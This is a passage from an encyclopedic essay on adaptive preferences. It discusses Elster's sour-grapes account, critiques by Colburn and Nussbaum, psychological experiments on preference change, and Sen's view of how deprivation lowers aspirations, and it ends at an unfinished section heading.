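# Adaptive preferences and whether values formed by circumstance deserve deference

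## What an adaptive preference is and what deference to it would mean

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person holds because of what was, or seemed to be, available to them. The usual illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox who fails to reach a bunch of grapes and walks away saying they are sour. The Roman fabulist Phaedrus used the story to criticize people who disparage whatever they cannot get. La Fontaine, retelling it in the seventeenth century, ended by asking whether the fox's response was not better than complaining. Philosophers and economists still disagree along roughly these lines about cases involving poverty, oppression and disability.

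The term "adaptive preference" comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). Its title chapter (reissued 2016) starts from a problem for utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare overall. It is unclear why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if those wants may come from a process that has already closed off the choice. A utilitarian who measures welfare by wants can find no loss in shutting the fox in the fable out of the vineyard, since the fox thought the grapes were sour anyway. But he thought so only because he was convinced that he would never get them, so his opinion is a questionable defence of shutting him out.

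In a preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the fox is mistaken in thinking the grapes are sour. If he had instead stopped wanting them, or come to want not to eat them, he would be making no mistake and would have what he wanted. This case is harder because the fox has no false belief that tasting a grape could correct.

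Suppose two people both say that their lives are going well. One is a farm labourer who grew up in severe poverty and is still short of food, with no clinic within a day's walk. The other is a teacher who lost the use of his legs in a car crash twenty years ago. Outsiders expected both of them to be unhappy. These people are hypothetical, but the pattern is familiar. The economist Amartya Sen wrote that people who are hungry, homeless and ill can still rank high in happiness if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies", a passage that Ingrid Robeyns quotes in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* (Menzel, Dolan and colleagues, 2002) starts from the observation that disabled and chronically ill people generally rate their lives more highly than people who only imagine being in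 their condition.

The labourer and the teacher said the same thing, so their reports alone don't show that poverty has damaged the labourer while the teacher has learned something. The labourer may know things about living on very little that a visitor does not, and the teacher may have persuaded himself not to mind. Many readers will still judge the two differently, and they may be right, but they are relying on a view about poverty and paralysis that they held before either person spoke.

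This is also a reason to be careful with definitions. Robeyns describes adaptation in general terms as a mismatch between a person's own assessment of their life and their objective situation. For deprived people, the worry is that they report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. This describes the worry adequately but is awkward as a definition, since anyone applying it has to know already how good the circumstances are, which is what is in dispute in the teacher's case. A definition by cause alone (the person has this preference because of what was or seemed available) leaves open whether the preference is defective. Elster himself used the term more narrowly, for changes that happen without the person's awareness.

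### Preferences, options and adaptation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". Because it is comparative, a preference differs from a desire, which can be for one thing alone. It also differs from a choice, although the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop the mental states altogether. Economists have largely not followed him. The distinction between preference and choice matters in the labourer's case. She never visits a clinic, but there is none nearby, so we can infer very little from her behaviour about whether she prefers being treated to not being treated.

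A person's feasible set is the set of options they can actually obtain. On the textbook picture, a person's ranking covers all the alternatives and is independent of the feasible set. Constraints rule out some alternatives, and the person takes the best of what remains. Write *g* for eating the grapes, *w* for walking away, and *g* ≻ *w* for "the fox prefers *g* to *w*". At the start *g* ≻ *w*, but the feasible set contains only *w*, so the fox gets his second choice. After he adapts, *w* ≻ *g*, and he gets his first choice even though the feasible set is the same. In Elster's terms, the constraints have shaped the preference that was supposed to choose among the options they left.

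Holton considers the extreme case, in which preferences adapt without limit to whatever is on offer. A policy that gave the fox grapes would leave him preferring grapes, a policy that kept him out would leave him preferring to walk, and both would satisfy him completely. The instruction to satisfy preferences would then give no reason to choose one policy over the other. Holton also objects, relying more on intuition, that even a fox who makes the best of things would have done better with the grapes.

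The word "seemed" in the definition matters too, because people adapt to the options they believe they have. Robeyns notes that a group brought up to have low ambitions may leave an opportunity off its list of what matters because it believes the opportunity is unachievable, even though it is achievable, perhaps after some social change. An individual can also have an opportunity without knowing it.

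The fox once wanted the grapes and gave them up, but many people with adaptive preferences never formed the competing want at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of an orphan monk who began his training at the earliest age and has lived a very sheltered life. He can now stay a monk or become a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he has no conception of either job, and he stays. Like the monk, the labourer probably never wanted much of what she lacks, while the teacher is closer to the fox because he could walk until he was injured.

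Someone who gives up a want can usually remember having it and what it was like to lose it. Someone who never formed the want has no such memory to consult, and may not have a hidden preference to find. Philosophers call a ranking incomplete when it leaves some pair of options unranked, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes several ways this can happen. Sometimes the person already has a ranking and can discover it by reflection or by observing themselves. The monk would then learn from a week in the garden what he preferred all along. In other cases, the ranking could be completed in several ways, and nothing yet settles which. The monk might become a gardener after a summer of gardening or a cook after a summer in the kitchen, and beforehand there would be no answer to which he "really" prefers.

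Adaptation is the broader term, covering any change of wants, feelings or standards that follows a change or a limit in circumstances. It doesn't imply that the change is good or bad. In *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022) criticize psychologists for modelling adaptation too closely on the senses, as if people got used to unemployment the way eyes get used to bright light. They distinguish the change in measured well-being from the many processes that produce it. Suppose a woman who lives beside a busy road tells a surveyor that the traffic is no trouble. The surveyor would record the same answer whether she no longer hears it, hears it but pays no attention, notices it but judges that it matters little next to the low rent, minds it a good deal but thinks it ungrateful to say so, or has moved her bed to the back of the house.

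### Why the desire theory has the most trouble

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it, into three kinds. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold, in the simple version that Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* sets out, that what is good for people is getting what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people for reasons beyond pleasure and the satisfaction of desire.

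An objective list theorist can say that hunger makes the labourer's life worse whatever she thinks about it, but will find it difficult to defend the list, especially to the teacher if it includes walking. A hedonist must grant that if the labourer really enjoys her days, they are good days, and that adapting has improved them. Many people find this hard to accept, and Robeyns reports that adaptation is a common reason for rejecting happiness as the account of well-being. The hedonist can still investigate how the labourer feels and ask whether her answer to a survey captures it.

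Adaptive preferences are a bigger problem for the desire theorist, who measures well-being by the desires that the limit has changed. Holton observes that if satisfying desires is all that matters, changing a desire to fit the world should be just as good as changing the world to fit the desire. Desire theory is also the theory closest to public policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being, it became dominant because of welfare economists, who found pleasures hard to measure and compare, and turned to preferences, which they could infer from people's choices.

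Desire theorists can try counting only some desires. Derek Parfit imagined a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for more of it every morning. If satisfying more desires always made a life better, people would have good reason to start taking it. One way out is to give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, since most would rather not be addicts. But the monk has a preference about his life as a whole, and he formed it with no idea of the alternatives. So the theorist turns to what people would want if they were informed. Many philosophers who tie well-being to a person's own attitudes similarly hold that only attitudes held under ideal conditions should count. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) gives adaptation to oppression as one reason for this view, but argues against it.

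### Three questions about deference

To defer to a preference is to treat it as settling, or as strong evidence of, what is good for the person or what others should do for them. That covers several decisions which people often run together. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, lists morality, the personal good and political justice as separate domains in which preferences matter, and it helps to ask separately:

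- Is the preference evidence of what is good for the person?
- May other people override it?
- Should a government build public policy on it?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone could hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still believe that nobody may interfere with another person's life for that person's own good.

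Health economists rate states of health on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. Suppose a teacher who has been paralyzed for twenty years rates his own life at 0.9, while people who only imagine paralysis rate it at 0.6 (both figures are hypothetical). His rating looks like good evidence about his life because he has lived it. Nobody may force treatment on him, even if his rating is badly wrong.

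In health policy, economists compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life multiplied by their rating on the scale. An operation that spares someone ten years of paralysis gains 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 QALY using the teacher's rating of 0.9, and 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 using the outsiders' rating of 0.6. A drug that gives a paralysed person ten more years of life gains 9 QALYs using his rating and 6 using theirs. A health service that defers to the teacher will therefore do more to extend the lives of paralysed people and less to prevent paralysis.

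He may not want this. He can think his life is good and also think that the government should spend heavily to spare other people the crash. His 0.9 rating leaves out whatever he went through to reach it. Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, discusses the gap between patients' ratings and the public's in this context. Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, accept that patients may reach high levels of well-being because they learn to adapt, but want the values used in allocation to show how they adapted. Menzel and colleagues ask whether adaptation makes patients' ratings morally questionable for this purpose. To answer, they break adaptation into its basic elements, which seems sensible given how many things the word covers.

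The answers may differ in the labourer's case. Her contentment may be weak evidence that she is doing well without a clinic. Forcing her to go to one would still be wrong, but the government should probably build it anyway.

### Adjusting to a limit and learning from experience

Most of the disagreement about adaptive preferences is about whether a person has adjusted to a limit or learned from experience. A person adjusts when a want changes because an option is out of reach, and would have changed whatever the option was like. The fox would have stopped wanting the grapes however sweet they were. A person learns when a want changes because they have found out what something is like. The new want then has support that would remain even if the old option became available. Klausen and colleagues conclude that adaptation can be good or bad, depending on the psychological and contextual details.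 Whether the person adjusted or learned is one of those details.

A single change in preference can come from both a limit and experience. Suppose the teacher climbed every weekend before the crash and joined a choir afterward because he could no longer climb. Ten years later, he says that singing with other people suits him better than climbing ever did. He has this preference because of a limit, since he would never have joined the choir if he could still climb. But he has also done both activities for years, as few climbers or singers have, and his comparison draws on that experience. He may now remember climbing as less enjoyable than it was, and if so, he may be unable to notice.

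## The view that the fault lies in how the preference was formed

Elster thinks the fault in an adaptive preference lies in how it was formed. Two people may want the same thing equally strongly and be equally content with it, yet one person's want may deserve less weight because of how they came to have it. He set out this view in a chapter for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), asking utilitarians why we should satisfy wants produced by a lack of options.

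Circumstances shape nearly everything people want, though, so Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from five things that look like them: learning, precommitment, manipulation, character planning and wishful thinking.

### Five things that resemble adaptation

Elster considers a farm worker who prefers to stay in the countryside although he would earn more in a factory. If he moves to the city, he may come to prefer it, either because he has learned what city life is like or because he has got used to it, as he once got used to the farm. If he has learned, his new preference should survive a move back to the farm, and a utilitarian can give it extra weight because it is better informed. If he has only got used to the city, moving him back would reverse the preference again, and a planner could not use his preferences as a guide, as in Holton's extreme case. Elster distinguishes adaptation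 from learning by whether the change can be reversed, although he grants that this test is rough, since some addictions are irreversible too. He also thinks that learning can have a drawback. People who grew up spending every second year in the countryside would choose between country and city with better information, but would have "less substance as persons".

Precommitment means deliberately narrowing one's own options. Some people, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They already want to stay together, and they create the barrier for that reason. In adaptation the barrier comes first, as when a wife comes to prefer her marriage because she cannot get a divorce. Elster warns that precommitment can turn into adaptation, because a couple who married to protect their love may eventually love each other only because they are married.

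In manipulation, other people shape a person's desires. The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, doubts that rulers can do this by trying. Subjects who glorify their rulers are convenient for those rulers, but on Elster's account the cause lies in the subjects themselves, who would find constant frustration unbearable.

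Elster illustrates the last two contrasts with a man who fails to get a promotion. If the man tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, that is wishful thinking, because he has changed his view of the facts. If he decides that the top job was never worth having, he has adapted, because he has changed his evaluation of the job. Elster calls it character planning if the man instead notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and sets about enjoying the free time that a less prestigious job allows.

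By this standard the fox is a wishful thinker, as Holton's point about the fable implies. Elster acknowledges this, but he uses "sour grapes" to mean the change in evaluation.

### Character planning

Stoics, Buddhists and followers of Spinoza all recommended shaping one's desires to fit the world, and Elster does not want to condemn them along with the fox. His chapter in *Sour grapes* opens with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. Kolm wrote that the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism, except that he reached it through an illusion about the grapes instead of by seeing that desire itself is an illusion.

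Elster expects adaptation and character planning to have different results. Adaptation usually means thinking less of what is out of reach, and it tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their situation requires. A character planner tries to think better of what is available. For example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or he can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Both processes reduce frustration, but character planning also gives people something to enjoy.

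Elster disagrees with the Buddhists about how far people should fit their wants to what is within reach. The Buddhists see frustration only as a source of misery, but Elster agrees with Leibniz that created beings need some unease to be happy. A sensible planner would therefore leave some wants a little beyond reach.

Elster also uses character planning to respond to Isaiah Berlin, who had argued that freedom cannot consist in being able to do what one wants, because a ruler could then free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. Elster agrees that such subjects are not free, but he thinks a person who has consciously trained herself to want only what she can get may properly be called free, because the wants she satisfies are autonomous, meaning roughly that they are her own.

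### The Industrial Revolution model

Elster also describes the reverse of sour grapes, where people want things because they cannot have them. Someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London has what he calls counteradaptive preferences. Such preferences can be ruinous. In Elster's example, a person starts with half a unit of one good and one and a half of another, and always accepts more of whichever good they have less of. They trade to (3/4, 1/2), then to (1/4, 3/4), then to (3/8, 1/4). Each trade looks like an improvement, but the total falls from 2 units to 5/8. Curing such a person would make them more autonomous and better off, whereas curing someone of an adaptive preference may make them more autonomous but less happy. Elster built a model to show what a utilitarian must conclude about the latter case.

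Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the people of Britain. Historians answer by studying wages, mortality, sickness and employment. He adds the level of people's wants, because if wants rose faster than the means of satisfying them, people could have become richer and more frustrated at once.

The model has three states of society: pre-industrial (*x*), industrial (*y*), and a possible society (*z*) in which more people enjoy the benefits of industry, or everyone enjoys more of them. What people want depends on whether industry has arrived, so each state gets two scores. Elster gives no numbers, so the totals below are invented to meet his assumptions.

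| | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility by pre-industrial wants | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Total utility by industrial wants | 3 | 7 | 12 |

Before industry arrives, people live in *x* and prefer it to the alternatives. Afterwards they live in *y* and would hate to go back, since by their new wants *x* scores only 3 and *y* scores 7. They can also imagine *z*, which they would like much more. Yet they are less satisfied than their grandparents, whose score in *x* was 10. Elster says this story is not implausible.

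A utilitarian who works only with rankings can't recommend either *x* or *y*, because *x* is better by the old wants and *y* is better by the new ones. A utilitarian who adds up amounts of satisfaction would conclude that Britain should have stayed as it was, because people in *x* with the wants that go with *x* have a satisfaction of 10, while people in *y* with the wants that go with *y* have 7.

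Elster finds this unacceptable. He says the smallest loss of welfare cannot always count for more than the largest gain in autonomy. He thinks that, just as we would not want to solve social problems by handing out tranquillizers, we should not want people to tranquillize themselves by adapting. He quotes Engels, who called the cosy life of pre-industrial workers "not worthy of human beings". Elster does not claim that frustration is good in itself, and he says that the pursuit of material goods becomes an addiction at some point, but he does not think early industrial workers had reached that point.

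How far a utilitarian is committed to *x* depends on how *z* would compare with the old life once people had industrial wants, which Elster's assumptions leave open. In the table *z* scores 12 and the old life 10, so a utilitarian could defend industry as the way to get to *z*. Twenty years in *y* would lose 20 × 3 = 60, and thirty years in *z* would gain it back at 2 a year. If *z* scored only 9 by industrial wants, which the assumptions also allow, no amount of time there would make up the loss. Either way the utilitarian would be counting only satisfaction. Elster's objection would therefore stand for anyone who shares his judgment about autonomy, though he offers little to persuade someone who doesn't.

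Elster also admits a difficulty about the source of the frustration. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Good prospects may have given the soldiers larger ambitions or unrealistic hopes. A utilitarian could dismiss frustration that rests on an irrational belief, and might say that such frustration was all that went wrong in industrial Britain. Elster replies that even people who know their chances are modest can become acutely dissatisfied. He isn't sure that this answers the objection, and leaves readers to judge how serious it is.

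### What would make a want autonomous

More seriously, Elster never explains what autonomy is. He wrote in 1982 that he could not provide a criterion for autonomous wants. He could list ways in which wants go wrong, but could not claim that a want free of these faults was autonomous. In the 1983 book he settled for treating autonomy as a "mere residual", what is left after removing the wants shaped by irrational processes. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular. We need to know why adaptation is bad to put it on the list, and Elster's reason is that it damages autonomy, which he defines using the list.

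Colburn also finds three accounts in Elster of how adaptation differs from character planning, and rejects them all. On the first, adaptation is a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. On the second, adaptation is unconscious, but people rarely set out to become hungry or sleepy either, and nobody thinks this makes their wish to eat or sleep defective. On the third, drives shape adaptive preferences, while second-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer) shape planned ones.

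Colburn argues against this third account with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If second-order preferences have authority, she becomes more autonomous by suppressing her dislike of washing them. Friedman thinks the dislike may be more autonomous than the wish to be rid of it, and most readers will probably agree. Colburn adds that the woman's wish to be obedient could be a case of sour grapes, if she formed it because a chauvinistic society had little to offer an independent woman.

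Colburn's own proposal defines people as autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. He thinks they fail to decide for themselves when an influence on them is covert, meaning that it can explain their commitment only while they are unaware that it does. He borrows a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema inserts single frames advertising ice cream into a film, and the audience leaves wanting ice cream. They will say that they want it because it is delicious. If someone tells them about the frames, they may stop wanting it, or they may find other reasons to want it, and those reasons will then explain the want. Hunger is not a covert influence, because people can know why they are hungry and stay hungry.

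The fox fits this account well, because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realizes he believes it only because he can't reach them. A character planner, by contrast, knows what she is doing throughout. Colburn can therefore clearly distinguish adaptation from character planning and explain why adaptation is bad, although he concedes that his explanation won't persuade anyone who rejects his conception of autonomy.

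Colburn's proposal works less well for Holton's other fox, who stops wanting grapes. That fox could notice that he stopped caring because they were out of reach, and still not care. People often say this about old ambitions, and the labourer with no clinic might say that she gave up hoping for one because hoping hurt and nobody was going to build it. These changes are not covert, so Colburn's test gives no reason to distrust them. The philosopher David Zimmerman had raised a similar worry about Elster, which Colburn reports in a note. Some people with drastically few options deliberately get rid of every desire that makes them unhappy. Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation and thinks it much more troubling than ordinary character planning, though both are conscious and deliberate. Colburn can still ask whether such a person would, on reflection, judge her reduced life to be valuable, but she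 might well say that it is.

Luc Bovens looked for the fault in the person's reasons instead. As Colburn summarizes him, someone with sour grapes changes their ranking of a particular option without rethinking what makes options of that kind good, whereas a character planner revises those reasons as well. Zimmerman replied that Bovens's focus on the content of preferences leaves out important kinds of adaptation. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) develops a related idea with the example of a buyer who prefers a fuel-efficient car to one with a more elegant interior because she has a long commute. If the efficient car sells out, she can sensibly buy the elegant one, but she would be wrong to decide that fuel had never mattered much, because she still has the commute.

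This seems an improvement, since it allows that people can give up on an option without misjudging it. A labourer who has stopped hoping for a clinic but still thinks clinics are good has made no mistake. Someone deciding whether to build one could find out by asking her what she thinks of clinics, and would be misled only by asking what she hopes for.

### Experiments on devaluing what is out of reach

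Elster took his mechanism from psychology. Leon Festinger had proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their attitudes and actions conflict, and that they change their attitudes to relieve it. Jack Brehm devised the standard test in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. In many studies, participants rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower the second time.

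In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that ratings could spread apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a participant's real liking is 6.6 for one poster and 7.4 for another, and she rates both at 7. She will probably choose the second, because she likes it more. When she rates them again, she is more likely to give the second poster an 8 than a 6, and more likely to give the first a 6 than an 8. Her ratings therefore tend to spread apart even though her liking for each poster hasn't changed.

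Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated an experiment of this kind 10,000 times, with 80 items and ten imaginary participants whose preferences never changed. The usual pattern still appeared. Real participants have also shown it when they chose only after completing both sets of ratings, so their choices could not have affected either set.

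Experimenters have since found ways round the problem. In one study, participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen had shown only nonsense letters. Their choices could not have revealed what they already liked, yet they still came to prefer the destinations they thought they had picked. When a computer chose for them, their preferences stayed the same. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies with adequate controls and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of studies that mostly lacked them. So the effect seems to be real but less than half as large as psychologists had thought.

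The criticism itself is also disputed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect, although a version of it holds in a particular case. According to *When Flexibility Is Stable*, Sagarin and Skowronski showed that the artefact shrinks as people's choices become more random. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* reviews experiments free of the artefact and concludes that choice does change preferences. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, however, reports a new experiment that found no such change.

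This evidence differs from the fable because Brehm's participants turned down something they could have had, whereas the fox tried to get the grapes and failed. Studies of restrictions come closer. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some students also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others read that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Compared with students who read only about the experts, those who thought the change was certain liked it more, and those who thought it was likely but not certain liked it less. Frequent drivers accounted for both effects.

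Laurin and colleagues ran a second study to check whether the students had inferred that a law without opponents must be a good one. In it, 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving, either in the United States or in India. Participants who read that the ban was certain in their own country said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than it did to those who read the same about India. Those who read that the American ban was only probable said it mattered more. The Indian version contained the same information about opposition, so an inference about the law's merits does not explain the difference.

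Participants therefore showed something like sour grapes when the restriction was certain, and something like Elster's counteradaptive preferences when there was a slight chance of escaping it. This fits his account of release from adaptation, in which people start to resent a limit once they see that it could change. But the participants were answering online questions about a law they had just heard of, and their adjustment to a speed limit over a few minutes may not resemble the way people adjust to poverty over a lifetime.

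Laurin later studied real restrictions around the day they began, as the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes. San Francisco residents were more favourable to a ban on selling plastic water bottles just after it started than just before. The samples were small and made up of different people, 29 before the ban and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. In Ontario, Laurin questioned smokers twice about where they smoked, before and after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The second time, they said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported. Smokers who were questioned again just before the ban did not change their estimates. In Elster's terms this looks more like wishful thinking than adaptation, because the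 smokers revised a factual claim about themselves. The third study, which Laurin preregistered, found that Americans, including those who had wanted another candidate, viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his inauguration than before it.

The experiments closest to the fable are about failure. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, reports that Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent ran six of them with 1,304 participants. In most of them, participants took a practice cognitive test, and the experimenters told them at random that they had done well or badly. Participants then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy, proud and grateful they would feel if they scored in the top 10 percent on the real test. Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?* reports that participants told they had done badly expected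 less pleasure from success, and that the paper included a large preregistered replication. Because the feedback was random, the two groups did not differ in how much they had cared about the test beforehand.

These studies support Elster's claim that people devalue what they cannot get, often without planning to. But the studies detect this by comparing groups. If one student expected little joy from a high score, nobody could tell from that alone whether the feedback had lowered her expectation or she had never cared about tests. Elster concluded that ethics must consider how a preference was formed, because the preference alone does not always show where it came from. A government deciding whether to rely on the labourer's contentment would rarely know how it was formed.

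### The child who wanted to fly

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers a counterexample to the idea that a preference is faulty because of how it was formed. A small child wants to fly like a bird, finds out that people can't, and after a while no longer wants to. She did not plan this change and probably never noticed it.

She seems to meet all of Elster's conditions. She hasn't learned what flying is like, nobody manipulated her, and she need not believe anything false about it. If she grew wings, she might well want to fly again. Yet losing the desire hasn't harmed her, and she would be worse off if she were still grieving at forty that she couldn't fly. There is some evidence that letting go of goals is often good for people. Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* describes a review of 235 studies which concluded that adjusting one's goals is often a better response to difficulty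 than persisting. Elster could reply that many of the people in those studies changed their goals deliberately, but he can't say this about the child.

Elster could say that the child who stopped wanting to fly lost a little autonomy and gained more in contentment, since his argument about industrial Britain requires only that autonomy sometimes outweighs welfare. But if the loss is large for the pre-industrial worker and trivial for the child, the process can't explain the difference, because both adapted without noticing. Colburn could say that nothing covert happened to the child, because as an adult she can explain that she stopped wanting to fly when she learned it was impossible. But the same defence applies to a labourer who can explain why she stopped hoping for a clinic.

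The example counts less against Elster's original question than against his theory of autonomy. The owner of the vineyard can't defend shutting the fox out by citing the fox's indifference, because shutting him out produced it. Nobody keeps the child on the ground, so nobody needs her indifference as a defence. For the same reason as the owner, a government that never built a clinic can't excuse itself by pointing out that the labourer doesn't ask for one. This is a good reason not to base policy on the labourer's contentment, even if she is as happy as she says, but it doesn't show that she is worse off than she thinks. To show that, one would have to explain why a clinic matters to a human life in a way that flying does not, and one can't explain this by pointing to her history.

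## The view that deprivation lowers what people aspire to

Amartya Sen starts from what people lack and pays less attention than Elster to how their wants were formed. *The Standard of Living* (Sen 1985) describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who is satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen accepts that the man is happy and that happiness is worth having, but denies that it is the only thing worth having. He thinks a person whose life is full of deprivation cannot have a high standard of living.

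Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains how people come to be content with little. They may be used to inequality, unaware that their society could change, or convinced that the existing order is legitimate. Someone in that position has good reason to limit her desires to what seems feasible, since this saves her from constant disappointment. But her losses then hardly show up in a measure based on happiness or satisfied desires, which Sen regards as a defect of the measure. He would instead assess her capabilities, meaning her real opportunities to do or be things, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading, or appearing in public without shame.

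Unlike Elster's fox, who is irrational, Sen's deprived woman is being sensible given what she believes. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum adds that Elster is concerned with people who wanted something and gave it up, while Sen includes people who have gone without it all their lives and never thought it was for them. She also notes that Sen's examples all involve basic goods such as food and health, so he doesn't have to account for harmless adaptations, such as a child giving up the wish to fly.

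### How low expectations can add to deprivation

Sen also thinks that asking for little can leave people with less. Some researchers had reported that a typical rural Indian woman would not understand a question about her personal welfare, or would answer it by describing how her family was doing. They doubted that the idea of personal welfare made sense in such a society. Sen replies that thinking of the family's welfare and not one's own is the kind of attitude that keeps inequality within families going.

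Sen makes the point using economists' models of bargaining, in which two people gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, they choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would have if cooperation broke down. Sen suggests that the outcome also depends on what each person perceives as their own interest.

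In an invented example, a couple have ten portions of food and would have none if they separated. If each cares only about their own food, the product of their gains is largest at 5 × 5, so they share equally. If the wife instead counts each of her husband's portions as worth a quarter of one of her own, and he eats *h* portions, he perceives a gain of *h* and she perceives a gain of (10 − *h*) + *h*/4. The product is then largest when *h* is about 6.7, which leaves her with 3.3. If she counted his portions at half the value of hers, he would get all ten. The example is extreme because he gives her food no weight, and Sen specifies only the direction of the effect.

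Mortality data provide a check that doesn't rely on what people say about their own welfare. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's. This shows how much could be wrong in a society where few women complained, though it doesn't show that low expectations caused the deaths.

### Widows and widowers near Calcutta

Sen's evidence about complaints includes a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to Nussbaum's report of Sen's account, 45.6 percent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of widows. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective answer. The original source appears to be Lal and Seal (1949), *General rural health survey, Singur Health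 Centre, 1944*.

In the figures Nussbaum discusses, Indian widows reported less illness than widowers, even though widows in India tend to be especially short of food and medical care. She concludes that the widows had got used to poor health. She adds that the widowers may have been adapting too, since men used to being looked after may have felt unusually discontented once their wives had died.

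The survey is weaker evidence than the size of the gap suggests. Nussbaum infers the widows' actual health from the condition of Indian widows generally, and cites no medical examination of the women who answered. Widows and widowers also aren't directly comparable. In *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, Jensen mentions a six-year age gap between husbands and wives, and notes that widowers remarry more often than widows. If healthy widowers found new wives more easily, those who were still widowed in 1944 would have been sicker than other men. This could explain some of the 43-point gap, though probably not all of it.

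Even if the widows were ill, we can't tell from their answers whether they believed they were well or knew they were ill and considered it improper or useless to say so to an official. A doctor could correct a mistaken belief, but a widow who was keeping quiet would need to know that complaining would do some good. Whatever kept the widows quiet in 1944 was not permanent, since by 2004 older widows in India had a higher recorded rate of illness than older widowers.

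### Contentment, desire and value

The widows rated their health, and a woman who rates her health as good may still want a doctor. So it is doubtful whether the survey measured preferences, and the same question arises about much of what Sen says.

Sen distinguishes between taking pleasure in something, desiring it and valuing it. He thinks a person can learn to be happy without a thing and still value it. Desiring a thing also differs from valuing it, since we can sensibly say that we desire it because we value it, but it would be odd to say that we value it because we desire it. The labourer may be content and have given up hope of a clinic, but she has an adaptive preference in the strict sense only if she now ranks going untreated above being treated.

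An example that Sen uses for another purpose shows the difference. A person ranks bundles of goods the same way in two periods but gets less satisfaction from every bundle in the second. Suppose a small bundle gives him 8 units of satisfaction in the first period and 3 in the second, while a large bundle gives him 10 and then 5. If he has the small bundle in the first period and the large one in the second, his satisfaction falls from 8 to 5, although he prefers the large bundle in both periods. His ranking stays the same, whereas in Elster's model of the Industrial Revolution people's ranking of the old life and the new one reversed. A utilitarian who relied on rankings could therefore recommend the large bundle.

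Some of Sen's cases therefore challenge happiness as a measure of welfare much more than they challenge preferences. But he also thinks that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire" (quoted by Robeyns in LibreTexts). If so, asking the labourer what she wants may be no better than asking how she feels, and asking what she thinks of clinics will help only if she has some idea of what a clinic could do for her.

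### Whether poor people become content

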